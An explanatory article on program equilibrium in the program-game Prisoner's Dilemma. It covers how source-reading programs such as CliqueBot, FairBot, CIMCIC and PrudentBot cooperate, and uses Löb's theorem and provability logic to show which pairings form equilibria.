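# Whether different cooperative programs cooperate with each other in the program-game Prisoner's Dilemma

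## The program game and the problem of mismatched programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. In the program game version, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action, which can make cooperation stable. Researchers have found several different kinds of program that cooperate with copies of themselves, but these results do not show whether programs of different kinds cooperate with each other.

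The payoffs are those of Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, with Player 1's payoff first in each cell:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard 1988) points out that defection is also the cautious choice, because it guarantees at least 1, while cooperation may yield 0.

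### The program game

Each player writes a program in an agreed programming language and submits it without seeing the other's. A computer then runs each program with the text of the other as input. Each run outputs C or D, and the table gives the payoffs for the two outputs. We write p(q) for the action that program p outputs when given the text of program q, so if the players submit p and q, their actions are p(q) and q(p). If a program picks its action partly at random, the payoffs are averages over the random draws.

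Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, traced the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare with other files. A program in this game often needs its own text as well as its opponent's. The simplest assumption is that the computer supplies it, but Oesterheld noted that this assumption is unnecessary, because a programmer can write a program that reconstructs its own text (a quine). Howard gave a plain-English recipe for an algorithm that consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. To test whether another algorithm is identical to it, the algorithm compares the first part of the other with its own quoted text, then checks that the remainder is the same text in quotation marks.

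Programs can also run forever. This happens most easily when each program simulates the other, because each simulation then contains another. Tennenholtz prevented this by using a language without loops, so that every program stops, and Howard required an answer within a fixed time or number of steps. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) admits only sets of programs in which every program halts on every other. Oesterheld also allows a default action, such as D, for a program that never answers. The choice hardly matters for a program that only compares texts, but it matters a good deal for one that searches for proofs, because a search through all possible proofs need not end.

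A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different program while the other's stays fixed. In symbols, with u₁ for Player 1's payoff, the pair (p, q) must satisfy

u₁(p(q), q(p)) ≥ u₁(p′(q), q(p′)) for every program p′,

and the matching condition for Player 2. This is just a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. The difference from the ordinary dilemma is in the second argument on the right. When Player 1 replaces p with p′, the program q stays the same but reads a new text, so its output may change too. In the ordinary dilemma a player who switches to defection keeps the benefit of the other's cooperation. In the program game the switch may cost them that cooperation.

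Two programs that ignore their input serve as reference points: CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, since no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot. Two CooperateBots earn 3 each but do not form an equilibrium, because either player could earn 4 by submitting DefectBot. Two programs are compatible if they cooperate with each other and form a program equilibrium.

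### CliqueBot

The simplest program that achieves both is CliqueBot. It compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise.

If both players submit the same CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player earns 3. If one player instead submits a program with different text, the remaining CliqueBot defects, so the deviating player earns 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates against an opponent that defects against it, because it cooperates only with its own copy, which cooperates back.

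Several people found this program independently. Oesterheld credits Preston McAfee (1984) and Howard with the first demonstrations, and Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz with later ones. Howard, who called the program MIRROR, learned of McAfee's unpublished article only when his own paper was about to be printed. Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" and extended the construction beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. His more general program also compares texts, but it can prescribe any combination of strategies and punish whoever submits a different text. It can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure against opponents trying to punish them.

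The method's weakness is that it depends on the program's exact text. Howard saw at once that copying the program, adding a few spaces to one line and adjusting the quoted text to match produces a second self-recognising program that defects against the original. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives a version from logic, in which two CliqueBots that use different schemes for coding formulas as numbers defect against each other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, observes that translating the program into another programming language has the same effect. In each case, both players have implemented the same idea correctly, but they earn 1 each instead of 3.

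Such a mismatch is not an equilibrium, because either player would do better to submit an exact copy of the other's text. But this is little help to players who submit at the same time. If both switched to the other's text, they would have exchanged programs, and the programs would still defect. To cooperate, the players have to agree beforehand on one exact text.

The same rule makes CliqueBot defect against every other program, even one that would cooperate in return for cooperation. Against CooperateBot, for example, it defects and earns 4. CliqueBot and a different program can therefore never both cooperate.

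One repair is to give the program a list of acceptable texts. Barasz and colleagues considered this inelegant, since the programmer has to do all the reasoning in advance and must list only programs that would cooperate back. Howard proposed comparing only the subroutines that the two programs use for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the rest of their code can differ. He also described two programs, P and Q, that recognise each other but not themselves, which shows that different programs can cooperate if somebody writes them for each other. Nakayama defined a "kinship-recognizing" program that accepts both its own copies and a wider class of similar programs. These approaches all enlarge the clique, but they still depend on some prior agreement about which programs belong to it.

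A more ambitious repair would compare what the programs do instead of how they are written. However, as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) point out in *Program equilibrium*, no general method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. But a player in this game needs to know only the opponent's action in this one encounter.

### Programs that respond to behaviour

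Four later designs use this narrower test in different ways.

- FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.
- CIMCIC cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's cooperation.
- PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot.
- The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the result.

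Barasz and colleagues published FairBot and PrudentBot, and credited Vladimir Slepnev with the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) introduced CIMCIC in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. They use the name DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", for a FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a certain length. Oesterheld (2018) introduced the ε-grounded FairBot in *Robust program equilibrium*.

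Each of the four programs cooperates with its own copies in equilibrium, even if the copies differ in details such as extra spaces. But two players may choose different designs. If one submits FairBot and the other an ε-grounded FairBot, the first program searches for a proof about its opponent, while the second runs its opponent. It is then unclear whether the programs still cooperate and, if they do, whether the pair is an equilibrium, so that neither player could profit from submitting something else. Oesterheld raised this problem in 2022 and concluded that the four designs do cooperate with each other in equilibrium, assuming that proof searches have no length limit and that PrudentBot is slightly modified.

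### Proofs, and proofs about proofs

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms give the basic rules of addition and multiplication and the principle of induction, by which, if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule of logic. A computer can check a proof line by line. "PA proves A" means that there is a proof in PA whose last line is A.

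PA is a theory of numbers, but it can describe programs because one can code any string of symbols, including a program's text, as a number. The steps of a program's run are simple operations on strings, which arithmetic can also describe. "Program p cooperates with program q" therefore translates into a sentence of arithmetic. If p stops and outputs C when it reads q, PA proves that sentence, because one can turn the record of the run into a proof.

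Proofs are also strings of symbols, so PA can describe its own proofs. The sentence □A expresses, in the language of arithmetic, that some number codes a correct PA proof of A. Levine distinguishes □A, which is a sentence of PA and can appear as a line in a proof, from "PA proves A", which is a remark we make about PA from outside. □A is true exactly when PA proves A. Whenever PA proves A, it also proves □A, because PA can verify that the number coding the proof does code a proof of A.

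Duclaux and colleagues warn against confusing the absence of a proof of A with a proof that A is false or a proof that A has no proof. PA may have no proof of A and also be unable to prove that it has none.

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Work on these programs assumes that PA is sound, which is about as safe as any assumption in mathematics. Soundness makes FairBot unexploitable, because if FairBot finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, the opponent does cooperate. Consistency is a weaker property, which requires only that a theory not prove a contradiction, written ⊥ and readable as "0 = 1". The sentence ¬□⊥ ("there is no PA proof of ⊥") expresses the consistency of PA, and it is true if PA is sound.

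By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency. Kurt Gödel constructed a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to ¬□G, so G in effect expresses its own unprovability. Suppose PA proved G. It would then prove □G, by checking the proof, and ¬□G, by the equivalence, which is a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that the second theorem comes from carrying out this argument inside PA, which gives a PA proof that if PA is consistent, then G. If PA could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent PA does not.

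Adding the axiom that PA is consistent to PA gives a stronger system called PA+1. Barasz and colleagues illustrate the difference with DefectBot. PA proves that DefectBot defects against any given opponent, but it does not prove that it has no proof of DefectBot cooperating. A proof of cooperation would contradict the proof of defection, so ruling one out amounts to proving that PA is consistent. PA+1 can rule it out immediately. PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either, but adding that as an axiom gives PA+2, and so on.

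The last piece is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. For any sentence A:

If PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

The hypothesis is that PA proves the conditional "if A has a proof in PA, then A". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, PA can prove this conditional only in the trivial case where it already proves A, although those of us who believe PA is sound accept the conditional for every sentence A. Taking ⊥ for A gives Gödel's second theorem. The conditional is then □⊥ → ⊥, which is another way of writing that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove ⊥.

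Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's, which applies to PA and to any consistent extension of PA by a further axiom. Suppose PA proves □A → A but does not prove A. Then adding ¬A to PA as an axiom produces a consistent theory, since a contradiction from ¬A would give a proof of A in PA. The enlarged theory proves both ¬A and □A → A, so it proves ¬□A, the statement that PA does not prove A. That statement is equivalent to the consistency of PA together with ¬A, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's theorem.

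Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about sentences that express their own provability, where PA proves that A is equivalent to □A. One half of this equivalence is □A → A, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A, and A is true. This isn't obvious from the equivalence alone, which seems to allow A to be either provable and true or unprovable and false.

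## When a cooperating pair is an equilibrium

Löb's theorem helps settle whether two proof-searching programs cooperate. Determining whether either player would rather submit a different program requires only the payoff table and a few facts about each program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also separates these questions when checking that two FairBots form an equilibrium, calling them "on-path feasibility" and "off-path stability".

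A program can cooperate with its own copy without the pair being an equilibrium. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP with Oesterheld as guest, Filan (2026) describes a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own defection implies the opponent's defection. Against an exact copy, both halves of this implication are the same claim, so the proof is trivial and both copies cooperate. But the proof is just as easy against DefectBot, which always defects, so the program cooperates with DefectBot too. Either player could therefore earn 4 instead of 3 by submitting DefectBot.

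### A test for each program

Suppose that programs p and q cooperate with each other. Each player then earns 3, so the equilibrium condition for Player 1 becomes

3 ≥ u₁(p′(q), q(p′)) for every program p′.

Player 1's condition now depends only on q: no program can earn more than 3 against it. Likewise, Player 2's condition is that no program earns more than 3 against p. A cooperating pair is therefore an equilibrium exactly when no program earns more than 3 against either member.

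A program passes the test if no program earns more than 3 against it. We can check each program without knowing which program it will meet. If p fails, the player who submitted q has a reason to switch.

The test works only for pairs that cooperate with each other. FairBot and DefectBot both pass, but they defect against each other and are not an equilibrium, because the player who submitted DefectBot could raise their payoff from 1 to 3 by submitting FairBot instead.

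Every unexploitable program passes, because no opponent can earn more than 3 against it. The only higher payoff is 4, which a player earns by defecting against a cooperator, and an unexploitable program never cooperates with an opponent that defects. If no program uses randomness, only unexploitable programs pass, because any other program cooperates with some defecting opponent, which then earns 4.

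A program that randomises, cooperating with probability c, earns 3c + 4(1 − c) = 4 − c on average against an opponent that always cooperates, which is more than 3 unless c is 1. Oesterheld represents a random program as an ordinary program that takes an endless string of random bits as an extra input. If FairBot requires a proof that the opponent cooperates for every such string, it defects against any program that defects for some strings, and that program earns at most 1.

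Like CliqueBot and FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates. CIMCIC needs only a proof that if it cooperates, so does the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues point out that this weaker condition is enough to make CIMCIC unexploitable too. If CIMCIC finds the proof, the implication is true by soundness, and since CIMCIC then cooperates, the opponent does as well.

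This argument holds for any proof budget k, the maximum length of proof the program searches for. If k is too small, FairBot or CIMCIC can defect where a longer search would have led to cooperation, but neither can be exploited.

### Two cooperating pairs that are not equilibria

CooperateBot and FairBot cooperate with each other, because FairBot finds a proof in PA that CooperateBot cooperates. The player who submitted CooperateBot cannot do better, since FairBot passes the test. But CooperateBot fails it, and the player who submitted FairBot can earn 4 by switching to DefectBot. The same happens if CIMCIC or the ε-grounded FairBot replaces FairBot, since both also cooperate with CooperateBot.

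Barasz and colleagues complain that FairBot "wastes utility" against CooperateBot, earning 3 where it could have earned 4. The test concerns how well other programs do against FairBot, so FairBot can miss this gain and still pass. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and earns the 4, so those two never form a cooperating pair.

A subtler failure involves JustBot, which Barasz and colleagues define to cooperate if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and to defect otherwise. JustBot's text includes a copy of FairBot's. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that FairBot cooperates with itself, so JustBot cooperates with FairBot. PA can also prove that JustBot's search succeeds, so FairBot finds a proof that JustBot cooperates with it, and FairBot cooperates too.

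Now suppose the player who submitted FairBot switches to a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text. PA proves that the new program cooperates with FairBot, since this only requires comparing two identical texts. JustBot finds that proof and cooperates. But JustBot's text differs from FairBot's, so the new program defects against JustBot and earns 4.

JustBot and FairBot take the same action against every opponent, because each cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. In FairBot's case the proof shows how the opponent will act in the current match, but in JustBot's case it shows only how the opponent would act against FairBot. So whether a program passes the test depends on both its own choices and whether opponents can tell its text apart from another program's.

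Barasz and colleagues prove that only a text-comparing program of this kind can exploit JustBot. They define a class of "modal agents", whose choices depend only on what is provable about the opponent's actions against them and against certain simpler programs. PA proves that FairBot and JustBot behave identically, so a modal agent cannot cooperate with one and defect against the other. JustBot and FairBot would form an equilibrium if players could submit only modal agents, but the program game has no such restriction. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anything like JustBot would arise naturally, but the example shows that a proof of equilibrium has to cover every program a player could submit.

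### An exploitable program that passes

The ε-grounded FairBot is exploitable because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. A constant defector can exploit tit for tat only in the first round. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, DefectBot earns 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. DefectBot therefore earns 1 + 3ε on average, and the ε-grounded FairBot earns 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, these payoffs are 1.3 and 0.9. DefectBot does better than its opponent, but much worse than a program that cooperates and earns 3.

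To find the largest ε that passes, we have to consider every program, including those that randomise. The payoffs have a convenient structure, which Oesterheld explains in the interview with Filan: each player chooses between keeping 1 and giving the other player 3. A player's average payoff is therefore

1 − (own probability of cooperating) + 3 × (other player's probability of cooperating).

Suppose a deviating program cooperates against the ε-grounded FairBot with probability c. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it runs the deviating program on the same input as in the real match, so this run also produces cooperation with probability c. In total, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and the deviator earns

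1 − c + 3[ε + (1 − ε)c] = 1 + 3ε + c(2 − 3ε).

This payoff changes linearly from 1 + 3ε at c = 0 to 3 at c = 1. If ε is below 2/3, the payoff rises with c, so the deviator does best by always cooperating and earns 3. If ε is exactly 2/3, every program earns 3. If ε is above 2/3, the payoff falls as c rises, and DefectBot earns more than 3. The ε-grounded FairBot therefore passes the test exactly when ε ≤ 2/3, the limit Oesterheld gives for pairs of these programs.

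For other payoffs, let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. DefectBot then earns εT + (1 − ε)P on average, which is no more than R if

ε ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

With the payoffs used here, the bound is (3 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 2/3. In general, the bound rules out only a profitable deviation to constant defection. Here it also rules out profitable deviations to programs that randomise, because R + P = T + S makes the deviator's payoff linear in c. If T were 7 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the bound would be 1/3. But even with a very small ε, a program that cooperated with probability 5/6 would earn about 3.08, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so the ε-grounded FairBot would fail the test.

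### Choosing programs independently

Suppose all the programs in a set pass the test and every two of them cooperate, including two copies of the same program. Any two programs from the set then form an equilibrium, because they cooperate and both pass. Oesterheld used this argument for FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot. If ε ≤ 2/3, no program can do better against any of these four than mutual cooperation, so showing that every pair cooperates is enough to show that every pair is an equilibrium.

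The programs are also interchangeable when each player draws one from the set at random, with any probabilities. Every possible draw produces a cooperating pair, so both players earn 3. If Player 1 submits another program p′, Player 1 earns at most 3 against each program Player 2 might draw, and therefore at most 3 on average. The same is true for Player 2, so any pair of such mixtures is an equilibrium. Neither player needs to know the other's probabilities.

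Even if both programs pass the test, they must also cooperate with each other. For example, two CliqueBots that differ by a single space both pass, and each forms an equilibrium with a copy of itself, but they defect against each other. Players can therefore each pick a program that belongs to some cooperative equilibrium and still fail to cooperate.

If the players choose independently and with equal probability among n such texts, their choices match with probability 1/n. The average payoff is 1 + 2/n, which is 2 for two texts and 1.2 for ten. These random choices are also an equilibrium, because every text on the list is equally likely to match and any other program earns at most 1. Players who have no way to agree on a text can therefore stay at an average payoff well below 3.

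Duclaux and colleagues use a general result that helps explain the contrast. In any finite two-player game, the equilibria form a finite number of blocks, and within a block, any of one player's strategies combined with any of the other's is an equilibrium. In a game with a finite list of programs, all pairs from an interchangeable set lie in one block, while the equilibria of A with itself and B with itself lie in different blocks.

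A mixture of programs can pass the test even if some of them would fail alone. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes a player who randomises over a sequence of programs. Level 0 is CooperateBot, level 1 cooperates if the opponent cooperates with level 0, level 2 cooperates if the opponent cooperates with level 1, and so on. An opponent that defects against CooperateBot gains 1 if it meets CooperateBot, but loses 3 if it meets level 1. Similarly, defecting against any other level gains 1 at that level and loses 3 at the next. Defecting does not raise the opponent's expected payoff as long as each level is at least a third as likely as the one below it.

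Suppose the player picks a level by starting at the bottom and stopping at each level with probability ε. Each level is then 1 − ε times as likely as the one below, so the condition is 1 − ε ≥ 1/3, or ε ≤ 2/3. The same limit applies to the ε-grounded FairBot, which in effect randomises in this way inside a single program.

### The equilibria are weak

An equilibrium is strict if switching to any other program lowers a player's payoff, and weak if some switch leaves that payoff unchanged. Two copies of the same CliqueBot form a strict equilibrium, since submitting any other text lowers a player's payoff from 3 to at most 1. Two FairBots form a weak equilibrium, since a player facing FairBot earns 3 by submitting FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot or CooperateBot.

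A cooperative equilibrium is weak if either program tolerates differences in the other's source code. If q cooperates with two different programs that both cooperate back, each of them earns 3 against q, so neither is the only best response. This holds even if the two programs differ only by an extra space. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which makes its equilibrium strict but also fragile.

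Many of these free switches are harmless because they lead to another equilibrium, but switching from FairBot to CooperateBot does not. Both players still earn 3 after the switch, but the other player can now earn 4 by submitting DefectBot. The payoffs give the first player no reason to avoid the switch, and CooperateBot is much easier to write and faster to run. Filan and Oesterheld agree that running time matters in judging these programs. If longer running times reduced payoffs even a little, CooperateBot would earn slightly more against FairBot than FairBot does, and two FairBots would no longer form an equilibrium.

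A player facing PrudentBot does worse by switching directly to CooperateBot, which earns 0 against it. However, two PrudentBots also form only a weak equilibrium, because one player can switch to FairBot without earning less. The other player can then switch to CooperateBot, also without earning less.

A player facing FairBot could also submit CooperateBot with probability x and FairBot otherwise. Against this mixture, DefectBot earns 1 + 3x on average, which exceeds the mutual cooperation payoff of 3 only if x is greater than 2/3. PrudentBot earns 4 against CooperateBot and 3 against FairBot, so its average is 3 + x, which exceeds 3 for any positive x. Level 1 of the ladder defects against every program that exploits CooperateBot, but FairBot defects only against some of them, such as DefectBot, and cooperates with PrudentBot. How far a population can drift towards CooperateBot therefore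 depends on which other programs are available. In a game restricted to eight programs, excluding PrudentBot, Duclaux and colleagues found equilibria in which players submit CooperateBot with probability as high as 2/3.

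## Programs that search for proofs, paired with each other

FairBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot are all unexploitable, so any two of them that cooperate with each other form an equilibrium. It is easiest to work out which pairs cooperate if the programs' searches have no length limit, because each program then cooperates exactly when a proof of the required kind exists.

No computer could run such a program in full, because a search for a proof that does not exist never ends. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) therefore let the programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether PA proves a given sentence. They treat the oracle as a conceptual simplification and expect real programs with long enough searches to behave the same way.

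### Two FairBots

Suppose two players write FairBot independently, perhaps in different programming languages. Call the programs FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". FairBot₁ cooperates if PA proves B, and FairBot₂ cooperates if PA proves A. Both facts follow directly from the programs' texts, so PA can prove them. Barasz and colleagues get from there to cooperation in five lines:

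1. PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. PA therefore proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), where ∧ means "and".
3. PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because one more line turns any proof of "A and B" into a proof of A or a proof of B.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

So there is a proof of B, which FairBot₁ finds, and a proof of A, which FairBot₂ finds. Both programs cooperate.

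If the two texts are identical, A and B are the same sentence, and Löb's theorem applies directly to □A → A. Barasz and colleagues call this "a tidy logical accident" and prefer the longer proof, which better shows how the cooperation arises. Only line 1 depends on the particular programs. The other lines hold for any two programs, as long as PA proves that each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. This two-way Löb argument settles every pairing of FairBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot once line 1 is established for that pair.

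### Why the outcome is not mutual defection

Mutual defection looks just as consistent. If both FairBots defect, then A and B are false, so a sound theory proves neither, both searches fail, and both programs defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two FairBots with long but limited searches would do. About 95% predicted defection, usually because there seemed to be an infinite regress, in which proving that the first program cooperates would require proving that the second finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on.

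The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let M be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate", so that line 4 says □M → M. By the method Gödel used for his sentence G, one can construct a sentence Ψ that PA proves equivalent to

□Ψ → M,

or in words, "if this sentence is provable, then both programs cooperate".

Suppose that PA proves Ψ. Then PA proves □Ψ, by checking the proof, and it proves □Ψ → M, which is equivalent to Ψ. From these two sentences it proves M. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □Ψ → □M. Combining this with □M → M gives □Ψ → M. This sentence is equivalent to Ψ, so PA proves Ψ without the initial assumption. PA then proves □Ψ by checking that proof, and from □Ψ and □Ψ → M it proves M.

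The proof is finite and contains no chain of programs reading programs. The one fact it uses about the FairBots is that a proof of their mutual cooperation would cause them to cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. They cite the logician Raymond Smullyan's story of a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. In the story, Löb's theorem implies that the cure will work. They admit that Ψ is hard to relate to anything the programs do, and conjecture that there is a more direct proof that refers to itself as a whole and begins "this proof is a proof of C".

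Mutual defection fails because FairBot treats the two actions differently. It needs a proof to cooperate, but it defects by default. Barasz and colleagues call this the "positive criterion for action". Its effect shows up in the equation that A has to satisfy. FairBot₁ cooperates exactly when PA proves B, and FairBot₂ exactly when PA proves A, so PA proves

A ↔ □□A,

where ↔ means "is equivalent to". There are two obvious candidates for a solution. One is a plainly true sentence such as 0 = 0, which corresponds to cooperation, and the other is a plainly false one such as 0 = 1, which corresponds to defection. PA proves the equation for 0 = 0, since both sides are provable. For 0 = 1 the equation is true, because both sides are false, but PA cannot prove it. To do so it would have to prove that □□⊥ is false, and the consistency of PA would follow.

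Barasz and colleagues use a theorem of provability logic, the branch of logic that studies □. The theorem is that if PA proves that two sentences each satisfy an equation of this kind, it also proves that they are equivalent, so the equation has essentially only one solution. PA therefore proves that A is equivalent to 0 = 0. If FairBot's rule were reversed, so that it needed a proof to defect and cooperated by default, the same reasoning would show that two copies defect, as two copies of CUPOD do.

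### CIMCIC

Let A now be "CIMCIC cooperates with FairBot" and B "FairBot cooperates with CIMCIC". CIMCIC needs only a proof of A → B, while FairBot in its place would need a proof of B. Any proof of B extends in a few lines to a proof of A → B, since a conditional is true whenever its second part is. So CIMCIC cooperates if PA proves B, and PA can prove this implication, □B → A, from CIMCIC's text. As before, PA can prove □A → B from FairBot's text. These two implications are line 1 of the two-way argument, so CIMCIC and FairBot cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell prove the same result by working directly with the sentence "both programs cooperate". A proof of that sentence extends in a few lines to proofs of CIMCIC's and FairBot's conditions, so the sentence is true if it is provable, and Löb's theorem then gives a proof of it.

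Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other. If their texts differ, each still cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so the two-way argument applies again. If their texts are identical, A and B are the same sentence, and each program searches for a proof of A → A. This is a tautology, so both find a proof at once, and the argument doesn't require Löb's theorem.

If searches are unlimited, CIMCIC's weaker condition is equivalent to FairBot's rule, so CIMCIC cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. For any opponent, let A be "CIMCIC cooperates with the opponent" and B be "the opponent cooperates with CIMCIC". If CIMCIC finds a proof of A → B, it cooperates, and PA can prove A by checking the successful search. PA then proves B from A and A → B. Conversely, a proof of B always gives a proof of A → B, so CIMCIC cooperates whenever PA proves B.

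The two programs still have different texts, so an opponent that compares texts can treat them differently. They can also behave differently when their proof searches are limited, because a proof of A → B may be shorter than any proof of B.

### Telling FairBot from CooperateBot

CIMCIC shares FairBot's weakness of earning only 3 against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues reject the objection that it is only fair to cooperate with a program that trusts you. Their example is a person with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, so with suitable payoffs the virus is a CooperateBot. Nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading the infection. Many things in the world behave in a fixed way that happens to benefit us, and we exploit them without hesitation.

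To earn the extra 1, a program has to defect against CooperateBot while continuing to cooperate with FairBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that a large class of programs cannot do this. The result concerns modal agents, the class that includes FairBot and JustBot. Formally, a program X is a modal agent if there is a formula φ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

X cooperates with Z ↔ φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ).

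Here p is the sentence "Z cooperates with X", and each q is a sentence of the form "Z cooperates with Y", where Y is some simpler modal agent. Every p and q in the formula must appear inside a □, so X responds only to what PA can prove about Z's actions. A modal agent has rank 0 if its formula refers to no such Y, rank 1 if it refers only to agents of rank 0, and so on. FairBot's formula is □p, so it has rank 0.

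Suppose that X has rank 0 and that X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, so PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA also proves that FairBot's search finds this proof, and therefore that FairBot cooperates with X. PA likewise proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X, so p, the sentence "X's opponent cooperates with X", is provable in both matches. Nothing else in X's formula could differ between the two matches, so X also cooperates with CooperateBot.

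The result also covers CIMCIC, even though CIMCIC's condition mentions CIMCIC's own action. Barasz and colleagues prove that one can always rewrite such a condition to mention only the opponent's actions, without raising the rank. For CIMCIC, the rewritten formula is □p, the same as FairBot's.

A program outside this class could compare the opponent's text with CooperateBot's and defect if they matched, but a single added space would defeat this test. A more reliable way to tell FairBot from CooperateBot is to check how the opponent acts against DefectBot, since only FairBot defects against it. PrudentBot therefore includes this check, which it makes in PA+1. It uses PA for its other check, that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.

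### Why the second check needs PA+1

The second search asks for a proof of defection, and proofs of defection are hard to come by when the opponent is itself searching for proofs. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. Such a proof exists exactly when PA is inconsistent, and PA can verify this, so it proves

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot ↔ □⊥.

The sentence "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove this, but PA+1 has it as an axiom.

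CIMCIC follows the same rule as FairBot, so its defection against DefectBot is also equivalent to the consistency of PA, as is PrudentBot's. PrudentBot's second search always succeeds because DefectBot defects against itself, so PrudentBot cooperates exactly when its first search finds a proof that DefectBot cooperates. Oesterheld explains that if PA were inconsistent, all three programs would find whatever proof they were looking for and would cooperate with everyone. Ruling this out requires assuming that PA is consistent.

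A version of PrudentBot that uses PA for both searches defects against its own copy. To cooperate, it would need a PA proof that the copy defects against DefectBot. That sentence is again equivalent to the consistency of PA, so no such proof exists, and the two copies earn 1 each. For the same reason, this version defects against FairBot, CIMCIC and the ordinary PrudentBot.

The PA-only PrudentBot does cooperate with some programs. One compares its opponent's text with DefectBot's, defects if they match and cooperates otherwise. PA can prove what this program does in either case, because its behaviour does not depend on the failure of any search. Two PA-only PrudentBots defect against each other, but this is not an equilibrium, because either player could earn 3 by submitting this program instead.

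### PrudentBot with FairBot, with itself and with CIMCIC

All three pairings lead to mutual cooperation when the second check uses PA+1. For PrudentBot and FairBot, let A be the statement "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot" and B the statement "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot".

PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA cannot prove this, but it can verify the PA+1 proof and so prove that PA+1 proves it. PrudentBot's second check requires only that a PA+1 proof exist, so PA proves that the check succeeds. PrudentBot's action then depends only on the first check, which gives A ↔ □B, as for a FairBot. FairBot's condition is B ↔ □A, and cooperation follows by the two-way argument.

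For two PrudentBots, even if their texts differ, PA+1 proves that each defects against DefectBot. PA proves that both second checks succeed, so each program cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other does. The earlier argument then shows that they cooperate with each other.

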